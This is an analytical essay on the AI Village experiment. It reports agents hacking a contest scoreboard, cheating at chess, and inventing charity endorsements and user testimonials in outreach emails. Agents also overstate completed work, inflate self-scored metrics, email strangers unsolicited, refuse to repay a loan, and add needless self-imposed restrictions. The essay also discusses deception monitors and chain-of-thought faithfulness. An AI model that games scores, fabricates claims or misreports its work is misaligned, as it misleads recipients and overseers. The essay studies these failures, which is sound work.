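The hacking contest of January 2026 is a plainer case of cheating. The agents competed to break into the OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop used for training. Under the rules in AI Digest's *Hack the OWASP Juice Shop hacking playground*, agents could not share answers, and they got no credit for using published solutions and only 20% for using hints. According to Hindustan Times, some agents hacked the scoreboard and marked challenges as completed without solving them. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the same account from the Village's side.

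Neither source names the agents or gives the number of points they gained this way, so the final scores are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 finished first with 91 of 172 challenges. According to the model-written summary, this was the most anyone could have achieved without cryptocurrency, but the summary mentions only 17 disabled challenges and two that needed cryptocurrency, which would leave 153. The scoreboard was supposed to show which security holes an agent could exploit, and it no longer did, even if breaking into it is arguably fair play in a hacking contest.

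When AI Digest asked for an empty inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once, which required no hacking. This met the goal as stated, but people who want an empty inbox usually also want someone to deal with the messages.

These shortcuts resemble reward hacking, in which a model in training earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The Village agents likewise pursued a score without serving its purpose, but nothing they did in the Village changed the underlying models. The models may have learned to take shortcuts during training, but researchers can't confirm this from the Village, where they observe only the finished models.

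An experiment by the research group Palisade is a closer comparison, because it also tested finished models. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers let models enter chess moves through a command line, and that many models consulted Stockfish or overwrote the game's files. o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 readily did so, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated when prompted. Agents in the Village's tournament also used Stockfish, although nobody had built the tournament to test for cheating.

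The human-subjects study doesn't belong with these cases, because no agent got a better result by leaving out the condition, and Gemini reported the error once Claude had found it. Another commenter on the Redwood Research blog asks how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't judge its work accurately. Here, the agents' actions help to answer that. An agent that marks an unsolved challenge as solved has had to find a way around solving it, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 apparently forgot a step. The remedies differ too. A scoreboard that agents can't edit would have stopped the cheating in the hacking contest, but to fix the study, someone had to notice that its most important part was missing.

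### Open-ended goals in 2026

Tekofsky found that agents from late 2025 stayed on task longer, and that GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals for spreadsheets as o3 did. She adds that the agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. Goals from around the turn of the year fit this pattern. AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025* reports that the agents made over 52 exhibits, but visitors to the museum's main page could see only six. A week later the Village elected DeepSeek-V3.2 as its leader. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports that the agents then built a knowledge base and verified the archive, which was stuck on a machine the others couldn't reach. When the hacking contest began the following Monday, DeepSeek was still trying to paste the files into the chat, and Binksmith had to point it to the new goal.

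In both cases the agents finished making something before they knew whether anyone could use it, much as they had with the Global Data Mosaic. They did better when anyone trying the product could tell whether it worked, which is true of a game but not of a survey that still collects responses without its experimental conditions. AI Digest credits them with building a fully playable browser game with more than 30 systems during the sabotage game of March 2026.

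Agents also kept taking shortcuts, and in one week of June 2026 many used solvers to play video games for them. On 23 June, Tekofsky responded with a more precise goal, asking them to beat the hardest game they could while choosing every move themselves and using no code or cheats. According to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 then beat Stockfish at level 4, a weakened setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 won twelve different games, including some long text adventures. These results come from a model-written summary, but they suggest that some of the newer agents could play well when told not to take shortcuts.

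Even then, some agents swapped the goal for an easier one. Claude Haiku 4.5 collected more than 13 wins, mostly in arithmetic and Hangman, instead of trying to beat the hardest game it could. The summary still ranks it among the week's best performers. GPT-5.1 made the opposite mistake and spent four days looking for the stairs on the first level of a dungeon game.

DeepSeek's goal was to beat a game, but it wrote strategy protocols for everyone else's games and received six automatic nudges to stop idling and work on its goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that one of the protocols had helped it by making it check its inventory and notice a missing item that it needed for a puzzle. The automatic nudges could not take this help into account.

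## Three hundred outreach emails with invented endorsements

A month after promising survey participants things they couldn't deliver, the agents began emailing charities about a website for people in poverty. Only one charity, Heifer International, is known to have replied, and it turned them down. Before the goal ended, the agents were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the website around the world.

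### From a rejection to "social proof"

On 20 October 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could in two weeks. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks which benefits a person may be entitled to. After a campaign on Reddit failed, the Claude agents promoted the tool by email.

The accounts differ on how Heifer answered. Tekofsky reports two rejections from different representatives, one to Claude Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich mentions a single reply, which she thinks was probably automated. The model-written summary on AI Digest's timeline counts no responses, perhaps because the model that wrote it couldn't see the agents' inboxes. None of the three mentions a charity that accepted the tool.

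Opus 4.1 responded calmly to its rejection. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "engaged with our outreach" and must therefore have "read and reviewed our tool". But Heifer had written only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex, which it could have written without opening the link.

Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it, and that this was "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. Its message still mentioned the rejection, but no other agent asked what Heifer had validated. According to Kozobarich, the supposed validation went into memory as something to include in all future outreach. Agents writing to charities after that had no particular reason to reopen the old email containing Heifer's actual words.

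### What the agents told other charities

The later claims went much further. Tekofsky groups them by agent, not by date, so the table runs from mildest to most extreme and may not match the exact order in which the agents sent them.

| Agent | Claim in its emails | Closest thing to a basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer finds the tool "valuable" | Heifer had replied |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer tested how fast the tool loads | o3 had tested this |
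| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer's Senior Director tested the tool | a representative had declined it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer has fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities are joining | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | much the same, and Heifer sees potential for addiction recovery programmes | none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | "Heifer International validated and deploying globally" | Sonnet 4.5's claim, against its own rejection letter |
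| Agent not named by Kozobarich | Heifer's teams use the tool to check over 100 million people and save 90% of the screening time | none |

The claim about loading speed went to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. It was partly true, since somebody had run a speed test, and an agent with notes about that test and about Heifer's approval could easily have combined them. It is much harder to find an innocent source for the Senior Director, or for the 100 million people when the tool was less than two weeks old.

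Tekofsky thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most truthful agent in the Village until she read its emails. She says it independently invented roughly the same claims as Haiku 4.5. Both agents started from Sonnet 4.5's "social proof", but neither needed the other's emails to go on to claim full adoption. Perhaps both models had learned from the same kind of sales writing, where a satisfied client usually means that the product is in use somewhere.

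Claude Opus 4.1 was more cautious at first and mentioned both its own rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim. It had no strong reason to distrust Sonnet, which had corresponded with Heifer separately. But over tens of emails, Opus 4.1 stopped mentioning the rejection and added the claim of global deployment, which Sonnet had never reported.

### Few of the emails arrived

Tekofsky reports that the four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails within two weeks, first to charities and later to games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to work out why nobody answered.

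The model-written summaries give lower numbers: more than 50 charities and more than 120 emails about the game. The first figure may count organisations instead of messages, and the second covers only the first 11 days of the game goal. Tekofsky's total is probably more accurate because her team looked at the actual emails.

She doesn't report how many of the delivered emails contained false claims. If they were as inaccurate as the rest, around 20 people or more received false claims, including some about a real charity that had said no. Neither she nor Kozobarich mentions anyone sending these people a correction. AI Digest later told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

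Most of the emails didn't reach anyone because their addresses were invented, so few people received the false endorsements. This was lucky, and it won't last as models improve, because looking up an address is much easier to learn than restraint in a sales pitch. An agent that found all 300 real addresses and wrote the same emails would have looked more competent and done roughly eight times as much harm.

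### A puzzle game and a gradual drift

On 3 November 2025 the agents got a new goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. They copied the format of Connections, a New York Times game in which players sort words into groups, and emailed journalists and podcast hosts about their version. Unlike before, the agents were not building on a reply that Sonnet 4.5 had misread.

Tekofsky found that most of the agents started out accurately and began to make things up after about five to ten emails. Claude Opus 4.1 came to insist that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up or "brain break". Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied testimonials from such teachers, along with figures for how many people were playing. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. That claim would suit the benefits tool better than a word puzzle, so Haiku may have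 carried it over from its notes on the previous goal, although nobody has traced it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, since it claimed in its first emails that it had followed a gaming channel called Wanderbots "for years".

Tekofsky doesn't explain the delay, but the way the agents work suggests how it could happen. An agent writing its sixth pitch can see some of the previous five in its prompt, or at least its notes about them. It reuses the parts that sound good and tries to improve the rest. Suppose the third email says that teachers might enjoy the game. With a small change to that sentence, the fourth can say that the game is popular with teachers, and the fifth can add an invented quote from one of them. An agent that compares each email only with the one before would find little to object to. When nobody replies, the claims go unchallenged, and the agent has some reason to make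 the next email more impressive.

Researchers could test this by giving several copies of a model the same fact sheet and asking each to write 30 pitches. Half would see their earlier emails, and half would work from the fact sheet alone each time. If only the copies that saw their earlier emails drifted from the facts, seeing those emails would be the cause. If both groups invented users at the same rate, the model would be prone to inventing them, and the first emails in the Village would have been accurate by chance.

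The delay also complicates comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all truthful, and Tekofsky half-seriously names it the most honest agent in the Village so far. But if agents begin to drift from the truth after five to ten emails, seven is too few to know whether Gemini would have stayed accurate. It did better than GPT-5, which also sent seven and had already repeated the claim about Heifer and made up endorsements. o3 sent no emails, so it can't be compared with the others here.

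### The search for stated intentions

Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. Nobody can read an agent's beliefs directly, so AI Digest looked for agents that wrote in their chain of thought that they would make something up and then did so. When Tekofsky published her account of the emails in November 2025, the Village had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, and the team had not noticed any cases. The team also found no such plan behind the Claudes' emails.

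These false claims led the team to review the 109,000 reasoning summaries mentioned earlier. Tekofsky explained the following February that in the 64 cases the team found, the agents had, for example, given fake web addresses or reported actions they had never taken.

The two results are compatible because such cases are rare enough that someone watching could miss them. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen summaries would have about a 56% chance of seeing none of the 64, since (1 − 64/109,000)^1,000 is about 0.56.

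Tekofsky describes the search in only two sentences. She doesn't say whether people or a language model read the summaries, how they decided doubtful cases or which agents were responsible. She also doesn't report a test of how many cases the search would miss, such as mixing in known examples and counting how many it caught. The figure of 64 is therefore best read as a minimum, if the team checked each case before counting it.

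Even a complete record of the agents' reasoning would not reveal every case. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that a model's written reasoning was sometimes an inaccurate account of how it had reached its conclusion, even on realistic questions where the researchers had not planted a bias. An agent may also write down something more ambiguous than a plan to deceive. Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented its player numbers, its chain of thought contained only the phrase "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which would be an ordinary plan if the metrics existed.

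It makes more sense to compare the 64 cases with the number of false claims than with all of the agents' statements. Most of their reasoning is about where to click or what to type, which gives them nothing to lie about, so one case per 1,700 statements is not the rate at which they lie. Nobody has counted the false claims, but if most of the 300 emails were false, the two campaigns alone produced more than 150 false messages, over twice the number of cases found in the entire review. Unless the search missed most cases, stated plans to fabricate explain only a small part of what the agents got wrong.

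Laboratory experiments have found much more planned deception. *When Agents Lie* describes games in which three models each wrote down a private intention, announced to the others what they would do, and then acted. When a model broke its word, it had usually planned to in private. Where deception was most common, over 90% of broken announcements were planned this way. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another.

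Requiring agents to write a private plan before speaking may affect the results of such games, because it gives them an obvious place to record a planned lie. Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed that prompt in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Their agents, running GPT-5.4, gathered resources and talked freely in a simulation that made no mention of deception or strategy. The researchers still classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive when all the agents had compatible goals, compared with 21.65% when they competed. The Village is more like this simulation than the games. Its agents don't have to state their intentions, so the lack of a stated intention is weak evidence that they meant no harm.

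### Error, contradictory notes or deception

Honest error explains the start of the Heifer story well. Sonnet 4.5 stated its mistaken interpretation in its own reasoning before it told anyone, and the other agents had little reason to doubt it. But error doesn't explain the teachers' testimonials or the claimed years of watching Wanderbots, because there was no email or web page for the agents to misread.

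Tekofsky suggests that Opus 4.1 engaged in "doublethink", holding two contradictory beliefs without noticing. In its memory file, her team found both Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof and Opus 4.1's own note of the rejection, with nothing to reconcile them. Every prompt included both notes. They explain why Opus 4.1 could write that Heifer had validated the tool, since a charity might well like something it has no room for. But neither note mentioned any deployment, and the one about the rejection contradicted it, so they can't explain the words "deploying globally".

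The best argument for deception is that every invention in the examples Tekofsky gives made the product or the sender look better. A merely confused agent would sometimes understate its success, for example by telling a charity that nobody used a tool that somebody did use. People would call a human marketer who wrote these emails a liar without reading the marketer's private notes.

Still, an agent can produce one-sided falsehoods without trying to plant a false belief. A language model learns from text that successful pitches mention clients, growth and happy users, so an agent that writes the next plausible sentence of a pitch will mention them too unless something makes it check whether they exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's note about traction metrics fits this well. The model had thought about what the numbers were for, but apparently not about where they would come from. The agents made a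 similar mistake in the human-subjects study when they included the usual line about ethics approval in the consent forms.

Indifference to the truth probably explains more of the emails than confusion or a deliberate plan does. Indifference may be harder to fix than deliberate lying, because a monitor that looks for bad intentions will find nothing to flag. A monitor that required a source for each factual claim before an email was sent would have caught nearly all of these emails.

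Researchers could also test whether an agent had accurate information when it wrote a false email. They would load its memory file from that day into a fresh copy of the same model and ask neutrally how Heifer had responded. If the copy answered that Heifer had declined, the agent had the correct information available and wrote something else. If it answered that Heifer had adopted the tool, the error was already in the memory file. This wouldn't prove an intention to deceive, but it would show whether the false claim came from the agent's notes or first appeared when it wrote the email.

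### Overstated success inside the Village

The agents also gave their colleagues and the staff inflated reports. During the merchandise contest in summer 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it had sent promotional emails and set up pages for its shop on Instagram and Google. A fan wrote to point out that it had done none of this.

In the benchmark goal that followed, the agents tested themselves on tasks they had designed. Claude Opus 4 rushed through them, writing descriptions of documents instead of the documents themselves and building web pages whose buttons did nothing. It made a perfunctory attempt to test one such page, gave up, and reported success, listing features the page didn't have. It claimed to have completed more than 50 tests but had done only a fraction of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet announced a working controller for wheeled robots, though it had no robot and had run no tests. In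 the gaming week in August, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong, though it had not matched any pairs of tiles.

These reports also ended up in the Village's history. According to the model-written summaries on AI Digest's timeline, Opus 4 quickly got through more than 50 benchmarks, and Opus 4.1 probably won the gaming week, partly because it finished its mahjong game. Tekofsky, whose team had looked at the screens, says Opus 4 won that week. Anyone who used the summaries to measure the agents' progress would rate the agents that exaggerated most the highest.

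An agent's honesty also varied with the task, so its record on one kind of task is a poor guide to its honesty on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unreliable about its robot and its emails, but in the gaming week it correctly recognised that it was making no progress. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* reports that the Village team has not caught the Claudes cheating for a score, and that only the Claudes refused to use a chess program in the tournament. The team also accuses the Gemini models of casually making up data, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the most truthful emails.

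### DeepSeek-V3.2's relationship score

From July to November 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2's goal was to build as many good relationships as it could with agents outside the Village. It measured its progress by giving itself points. According to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a profile with a history written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, it once reported relationship quality of 84.25 points, "210.625% enhanced". Three other agents repeatedly warned it that scoring relationships would turn them into something like a sales database, and DeepSeek apologised but continued to keep score.

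DeepSeek then started a GitHub campaign on its own initiative and reported "7 technical comments" and a reply from a project maintainer. Its score reached 98. Claude Opus 4.8 checked GitHub and found that nothing had been posted, and DeepSeek's score fell to about 30.

Some details come only from The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026), an audit that language models carried out using the Village's logs and GitHub's public pages. According to the audit, the score rose from 35 to 98.2 in 3 hours and 49 minutes on 17 September. The logs contain no outside reply during that time. Two other accounts had written the seven comments that DeepSeek counted, at least nine hours before DeepSeek posted its own.

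The audit slightly complicates Opus 4.8's finding. DeepSeek's logs contain links to three comments of its own, but GitHub returns a "not found" error for all of them. DeepSeek may never have posted them, or someone may have removed them afterwards. Either way, commenting doesn't establish a relationship, so the comments couldn't justify a score of 98.

The previous day's events suggest how DeepSeek could have misled itself. It ran a script that was supposed to post a comment on ForwardDiff.jl, a software library for calculating derivatives. The script printed "EXECUTING NOW" but never contacted GitHub. A second script, meant to monitor the first, reported the action as "EXECUTED", but it was written to print that word whatever happened. A program's output is normally good evidence of what the program did, so DeepSeek may have believed the message. But the message was no better evidence than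 the empty file that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had once named after o3's imaginary mailing list.

DeepSeek made other claims before it had the evidence. It presented changing timestamps on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as proof that administrators were reviewing its work, then admitted that an automatic process was updating them. It reported that a run of mathematical results took 43 seconds, but it had run the wrong script, and the correct one took 563.9 seconds. It also admitted that some experiments it had "executed" for Kimi K2.6 were simulations, because it had no access to the models it was supposed to test.

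The Village team calls DeepSeek the most misaligned agent in the Village because it has the highest detected rate of duping other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once refused to help DeepSeek impose its made-up performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was recovering from its belief in a hostile adversary. The detected rate depends on how much gets checked. DeepSeek's work is mostly commands, links and counts, which others can check in seconds, and by 2026 its colleagues were checking. In October 2025 nobody compared the Claudes' emails with Heifer's reply until staff read the emails, so a detected rate from that month would have made those agents look far more honest than they were.

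"Duping" also suggests more intent than the published cases establish. DeepSeek usually admitted its mistakes once another agent found them, and it kept a public log of corrections with a link and a timestamp for each. An agent that wanted to deceive would have little reason to keep such a log. But the corrections didn't stop it from making more premature claims, and its colleagues had to spend time auditing it. In autumn 2026, DeepSeek did notice on its own that one of its staff-approved outreach emails overstated a claim, and it withdrew the email.

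## Unsolicited thank-you emails and awareness of real consequences

In the charity and puzzle-game campaigns, most of the agents' emails reached no one because the agents had made up the addresses. By Christmas 2025 the agents could find real addresses, and they emailed strangers to thank them for their work. Some of the strangers were furious, and on 26 December AI Digest banned unsolicited email.

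### A week of kindness

The goal began on 22 December with a message from Binksmith, who asked the ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025). An act counted only if the agent got confirmation that the person appreciated it.

The Claude models mostly sent thank-you emails. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to open-source software maintainers, Claude Haiku 4.5 to people in AI, and one of the Sonnets to craft bloggers. On the first day, Opus sent 11 emails and Haiku sent 24. By Christmas Day, Haiku had written to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The tally was then 157 acts, but the page's model-written summary elsewhere mentions "hundreds" of emails, so the total is uncertain.

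For each of these acts, the agents carefully checked that the email had gone out, but Binksmith had asked for proof that somebody liked the act. Under a procedure they called Law M, they looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then made sure that the Sent folder had grown by one. By Christmas they had one clearly positive reply, from Laurie Blake of the chair-caning business Caning Canada.

The email that became famous went to Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) used the Village's public logs to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 sent it. Opus found Pike's address in the record of a code change on GitHub, where an address can appear even if the person's profile hides it. It then needed four sessions at its computer to write and send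 the email. The first ended after it had typed the address, the second after the subject line and the third after the text. In the fourth, it clicked Send, saw the number of emails in the Sent folder go from 58 to 59 and declared the act complete.

Opus therefore had three pauses in which to ask whether Pike would want the email. Its messages from those pauses cover the fields it had filled in and what it still had to verify. It also had candidates for the next email, including Torvalds and Brendan Eich, the creator of JavaScript. Haiku had emailed both of them the day before.

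The email politely and accurately listed Pike's achievements. Pike posted it on the social network Bluesky with a reply that accused the AI industry of wrecking the planet and society and then having its machines thank him for striving for simpler software. He wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, received a similar email from Haiku. He answered with a sarcastic open letter, *Thanks AI!*, which described the email as expressing "an emotion unfelt". Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed this.

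Even accurate emails were unwelcome, because a thank-you note is valued for the trouble a person took to write it, and these took the sender almost no effort. When GPT-5.2 thanked The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, it added that no reply was needed, which at least asked less of the reader's time. But such an email was unlikely to bring the confirmation that the goal required.

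### The rule and the order of events

At the start of the working day on 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and AI Digest added the rule to their prompt. The agents stopped sending such emails and began to prepare contributions to open-source projects. So 37 minutes later he also ruled out comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, and the agents stopped that work too.

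The agents had followed the first instruction exactly, but their new plan would have taken time from much the same people. A maintainer can delete a thank-you note in seconds but may need an hour to review a code change. In the agents' defence, open-source projects generally invite contributions, and a good fix helps them more than praise does.

The agents spent the rest of the day on a guide to "consent-centric kindness", with a decision tree. GPT-5.1 contributed the line "Kindness without the option to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile." The agents also built a website where people could ask for help, as a community member had suggested. They asked Binksmith for approval to launch it, and when none came that afternoon, they left notes for the next session instead of launching it.

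The agents probably stopped sending the emails because Binksmith told them to, before they had found the complaints. According to the summary on AI Digest's page, the complaints came first and the agents changed course in response, but the summary seems to have the wrong date. It places the discovery of both complaints at 10:10 Pacific time on Christmas Day, 18 minutes before Opus emailed van Rossum. It also quotes an agent as saying that the complaints validated "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith announced at 10:00 the next morning. The agents most likely found the complaints ten minutes after that announcement, so we don't know whether the complaints alone would have been enough to stop them.

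The approval tool of April 2026, which slowed down that year's fundraisers, replaced the ban with case-by-case permission. An agent now submits the recipient and the text, and staff decide whether it can send the message. The criterion in AI Village's FAQ is that the message should provide "substantial value to the human recipient". The team introduced the tool because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it. Agents may still reply to people who write to them, and they may contact AI agents outside the Village without asking.

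### People who never agreed to take part

A month before the Pike email, AI Digest had published its account of the 300 emails with invented endorsements and remarked that the fictional addresses had luckily limited the damage. Willison thought this missed the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes and the problem was letting them email strangers without human review. He argued that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* took the same position from within the email industry, calling email that no human has decided to send "almost certainly spam".

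Binksmith replied on Twitter that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not really grappled with the question. The agents had email accounts because the Village tests real tasks that require contacting people, such as running a shop or organising an event. He conceded that AI Digest should probably have changed the prompt during the poverty goal. But he expected the wasted time to be "pretty minimal", and said that people had reacted more negatively than the team had predicted. *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking's report for the technology site Gizmodo, also quotes him defending the observation of agents as "generally valuable and important".

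He is probably right about the time, since 200 people spending two minutes each on an email would lose less than seven hours in total. But Willison objected that these people had no say. The 39 people who filled in the agents' survey chose to do so, while Pike was drawn into an experiment because he had once contributed code. The recipients also risked some privacy, because the Village publishes its agents' conversations by default, as a notice at the bottom of the email warned. The logs contained Pike's address, which Willison removed before quoting them. The emails also affected Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment, because they bore the name Claude Opus 4.5 and some readers blamed the company.

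With human review, the team loses less information than it may seem. When an agent requests approval, the team still sees the intended recipient and the draft message. It misses only strangers' reactions to the messages it rejects, and those strangers never agreed to provide them.

Review is harder to enforce. Willison at first thought AI Digest should have disabled the agents' email accounts, since an instruction in a prompt seemed too weak. He then realised an agent with a browser could register for free email elsewhere, so some instruction was unavoidable. The approval tool has the same weakness. If staff refuse a request, the agent gets a message telling it not to proceed, but it can still use its browser. Protecting strangers therefore depends partly on the agent's restraint.

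### Four parts of consequence awareness

Consequence awareness means acting with regard for the fact that an action is real, affects others and may be irreversible. An agent can do some of this and fail at the rest, so it helps to consider four parts separately: whether the agent treats its setting as real, foresees the effect on others, holds back when it should, and repairs the damage afterwards. These categories are only for sorting episodes. AI Digest doesn't score its agents this way, and there is no evidence that a model has four corresponding abilities.

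Claude Opus 4.5 knew at Christmas that it was emailing a real person. It chose Pike because he was real and admired, and it checked that the email had reached the Sent folder. But it failed to foresee how he would take the message, although people have complained about unsolicited email for decades and its training data surely included some of those complaints. It held back only when Binksmith told it to. By then it could repair little, because nobody can unsend an email that someone has read. The new rule let agents write only to people who had contacted them first, so it couldn't even apologize to most of the recipients, who had never replied.

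### What the agents say about their setting

Early agents took the world as real, but Tekofsky reports that in early 2025 they occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned events and experiments that they would attend in person. By late 2025, agents more often assumed that they were in training or an evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro had the day count right but reasoned, "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation".

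These two mistakes could cause different problems. An agent that thinks it has a body may promise to meet someone at a venue. An agent that thinks other people are simulated has less reason to worry about bothering them, though it might behave better than usual if it believes evaluators are watching.

There is little sign that such remarks changed what the agents did. Tekofsky doesn't connect Gemini 3 Pro's remark with any action. Three weeks earlier, the same agent had asked for a human volunteer to check its bug reports, which suggests it believed there were people outside. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote about "the simulation" in its notes during the 2026 charity campaign, but it kept asking people for real donations. The phrase may mostly be a way to explain the date. A model's training data ends months before people use it, so the end of 2025 may have looked implausibly late to Gemini 3 Pro.

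The Pike email suggests that believing the recipients are real does little on its own to stop an agent from sending unsolicited emails. Opus 4.5 showed every sign of believing its recipients were real, and it emailed them anyway. Researchers could look for a smaller effect in the AI Village dataset by comparing an agent's behavior shortly after it mentions a simulation with its behavior on similar tasks on other days.

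### An exposed password and closed accounts

In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro tweeted its own password, which AI Digest's timeline describes as an accident. Gemini was seeking technical support, so it must have thought that a real person might answer. It often clicked in the wrong place, so it may have typed the password into the wrong box. If so, the mistake didn't come from a lack of foresight. The timeline doesn't record whether Twitter suspended the account because of the password, or whether Gemini changed the password afterwards.

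Platform bans are better evidence because they happened repeatedly. After Reddit suspended o1 in April 2025, the agents tried the site again for their survey in September and their benefits tool in October, without success either time.

When a site bans an automated account, the agent can learn that it can no longer reach people there, and also that the site's owners don't want machines approaching their users. The agents acted on the first lesson and switched to email, much as they switched from email to GitHub in December. They could have inferred from the bans alone that strangers might not want to hear from them.

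The agents also had little chance to learn from one another's bans. o1 left the Village, along with its memory file, in the same month it was suspended. Of the six agents that ran the survey in September, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been there then.

In those early months, the agents' lack of skill protected the public more than their restraint did. In the 2025 charity campaign, o1 failed to send most of its emails, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only an invented address for its thank-you email to donors. According to *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, Sonnet wrote the email because thanking donors is known to bring in more donations. Eight months later, Opus 4.5 could send the kind of email Sonnet had attempted, but the Village's instructions had not changed to account for this.

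### The Ṁ5,000 loan

In August 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to repair some damage by repaying a loan of mana (Ṁ), Manifold's play money. According to the subtitle of AI Digest's account, "The Ṁ5,000 Loan", the agent borrowed from a stranger, bet everything on tennis and refused to pay.

Opus 4.6 at first planned to repay the loan. floomf2653 reports that it had bet on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, then noticed that it had hallucinated two of his Grand Slam titles. On the morning of 6 August, the day before the loan was due, it noted that it had no mana to spare and should seriously consider selling the bets, even at a loss.

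That afternoon someone broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account and sent most of its mana away, apparently without malicious intent. Opus 4.6 responded well: AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how it alerted the others, restricted access to a file, reported the break-in to the helpdesk and checked email headers to see who was really writing to it. When Opus 4.5 passed on a Manifold user's request that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the lender, Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message and asked the user to email it directly, though it did send Ṁ100 as a partial payment.

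By the next morning Opus 4.6 had more than Ṁ5,800, because Manifold users had been sending it mana. One of them, JimAusman, sent Ṁ5,000 and asked it to use this for the loan. Dozens of others sent Ṁ10 each, the price of a message on Manifold, and according to floomf2653 the messages told it to pay its debt. Opus 4.6 still refused. It wrote that sending Ṁ5,150 "would gut my balance and directly contradict my goal", even if someone gave it the full amount.

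On 6 August the agent refused to pay because it couldn't be sure who was asking, as a careful agent should after a break-in. On 7 August it refused because paying would cost it mana, although it could have paid and still kept about Ṁ650. It had already made a partial payment, so it presumably knew where to send the rest.

floomf2653 mainly blames GLM-5.2's warnings about a pressure campaign. But Opus 4.6 named its goal as the reason, and AI Digest's profile likewise concludes that it had taken on an obligation that its goal made awkward to honour. An agent whose task is to accumulate mana gains nothing by repaying a debt unless it also cares about the lender or its own reputation. The warnings may have made it easier to refuse by turning an ordinary creditor into an attacker.

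The agents then forgot the damage completely. Three of them drafted a post that described the users' payments as "community repair", a spontaneous effort to restore Opus 4.6's balance. Nobody lost real money, which is a good reason to test agents with mana. But the users had been trying to help Opus 4.6 keep its word, and the other agents remembered them as supporters who had rescued it.

### Careful or merely barred

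GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that joined the Village in July 2026, also traded on Manifold but stayed out of debt. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that when a spectator joked about lending it mana too, it formally declined all loans, gifts and repayment commitments. It had the advantage of knowing how the first loan had gone. Its memory file from November 2026 contains the line "No unsolicited human outreach", but AI Digest gives its agents much the same instruction, so the line is weak evidence of Sol's own judgement.

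Sol's caution eventually got in the way of its work. For weeks it reported on its checks and safeguards while making almost no trades. After criticism from outside the Village, it admitted that its self-imposed controls had become "goal-defeating paralysis", and it made about 16 trades the same day. It also declined nearly every outside request, including one for a wellbeing study, saying it was busy with Manifold. These refusals protected its goal, but they aren't evidence of concern for other people.

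*AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* reports that the GPT-5.6 models restrict their outreach more than their prompts require, and that GPT-5.6 Luna filled its memory with rules against bothering or messaging anyone. Luna's goal at the time was to contact other AI agents, which needs no approval, so its rules went beyond the restrictions it was under. A considerate agent would distinguish between a programmer who never asked to hear from it and an agent on a site built for agents. Luna's rules suggest it had learned to avoid contact, which is easier than learning to predict who would welcome it.

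AI Digest's approval records could help separate the two. If staff reject fewer messages from newer agents but accept just as many, the agents have probably become better at judging what a stranger would value. If both numbers fall, the agents may just be writing to fewer people.

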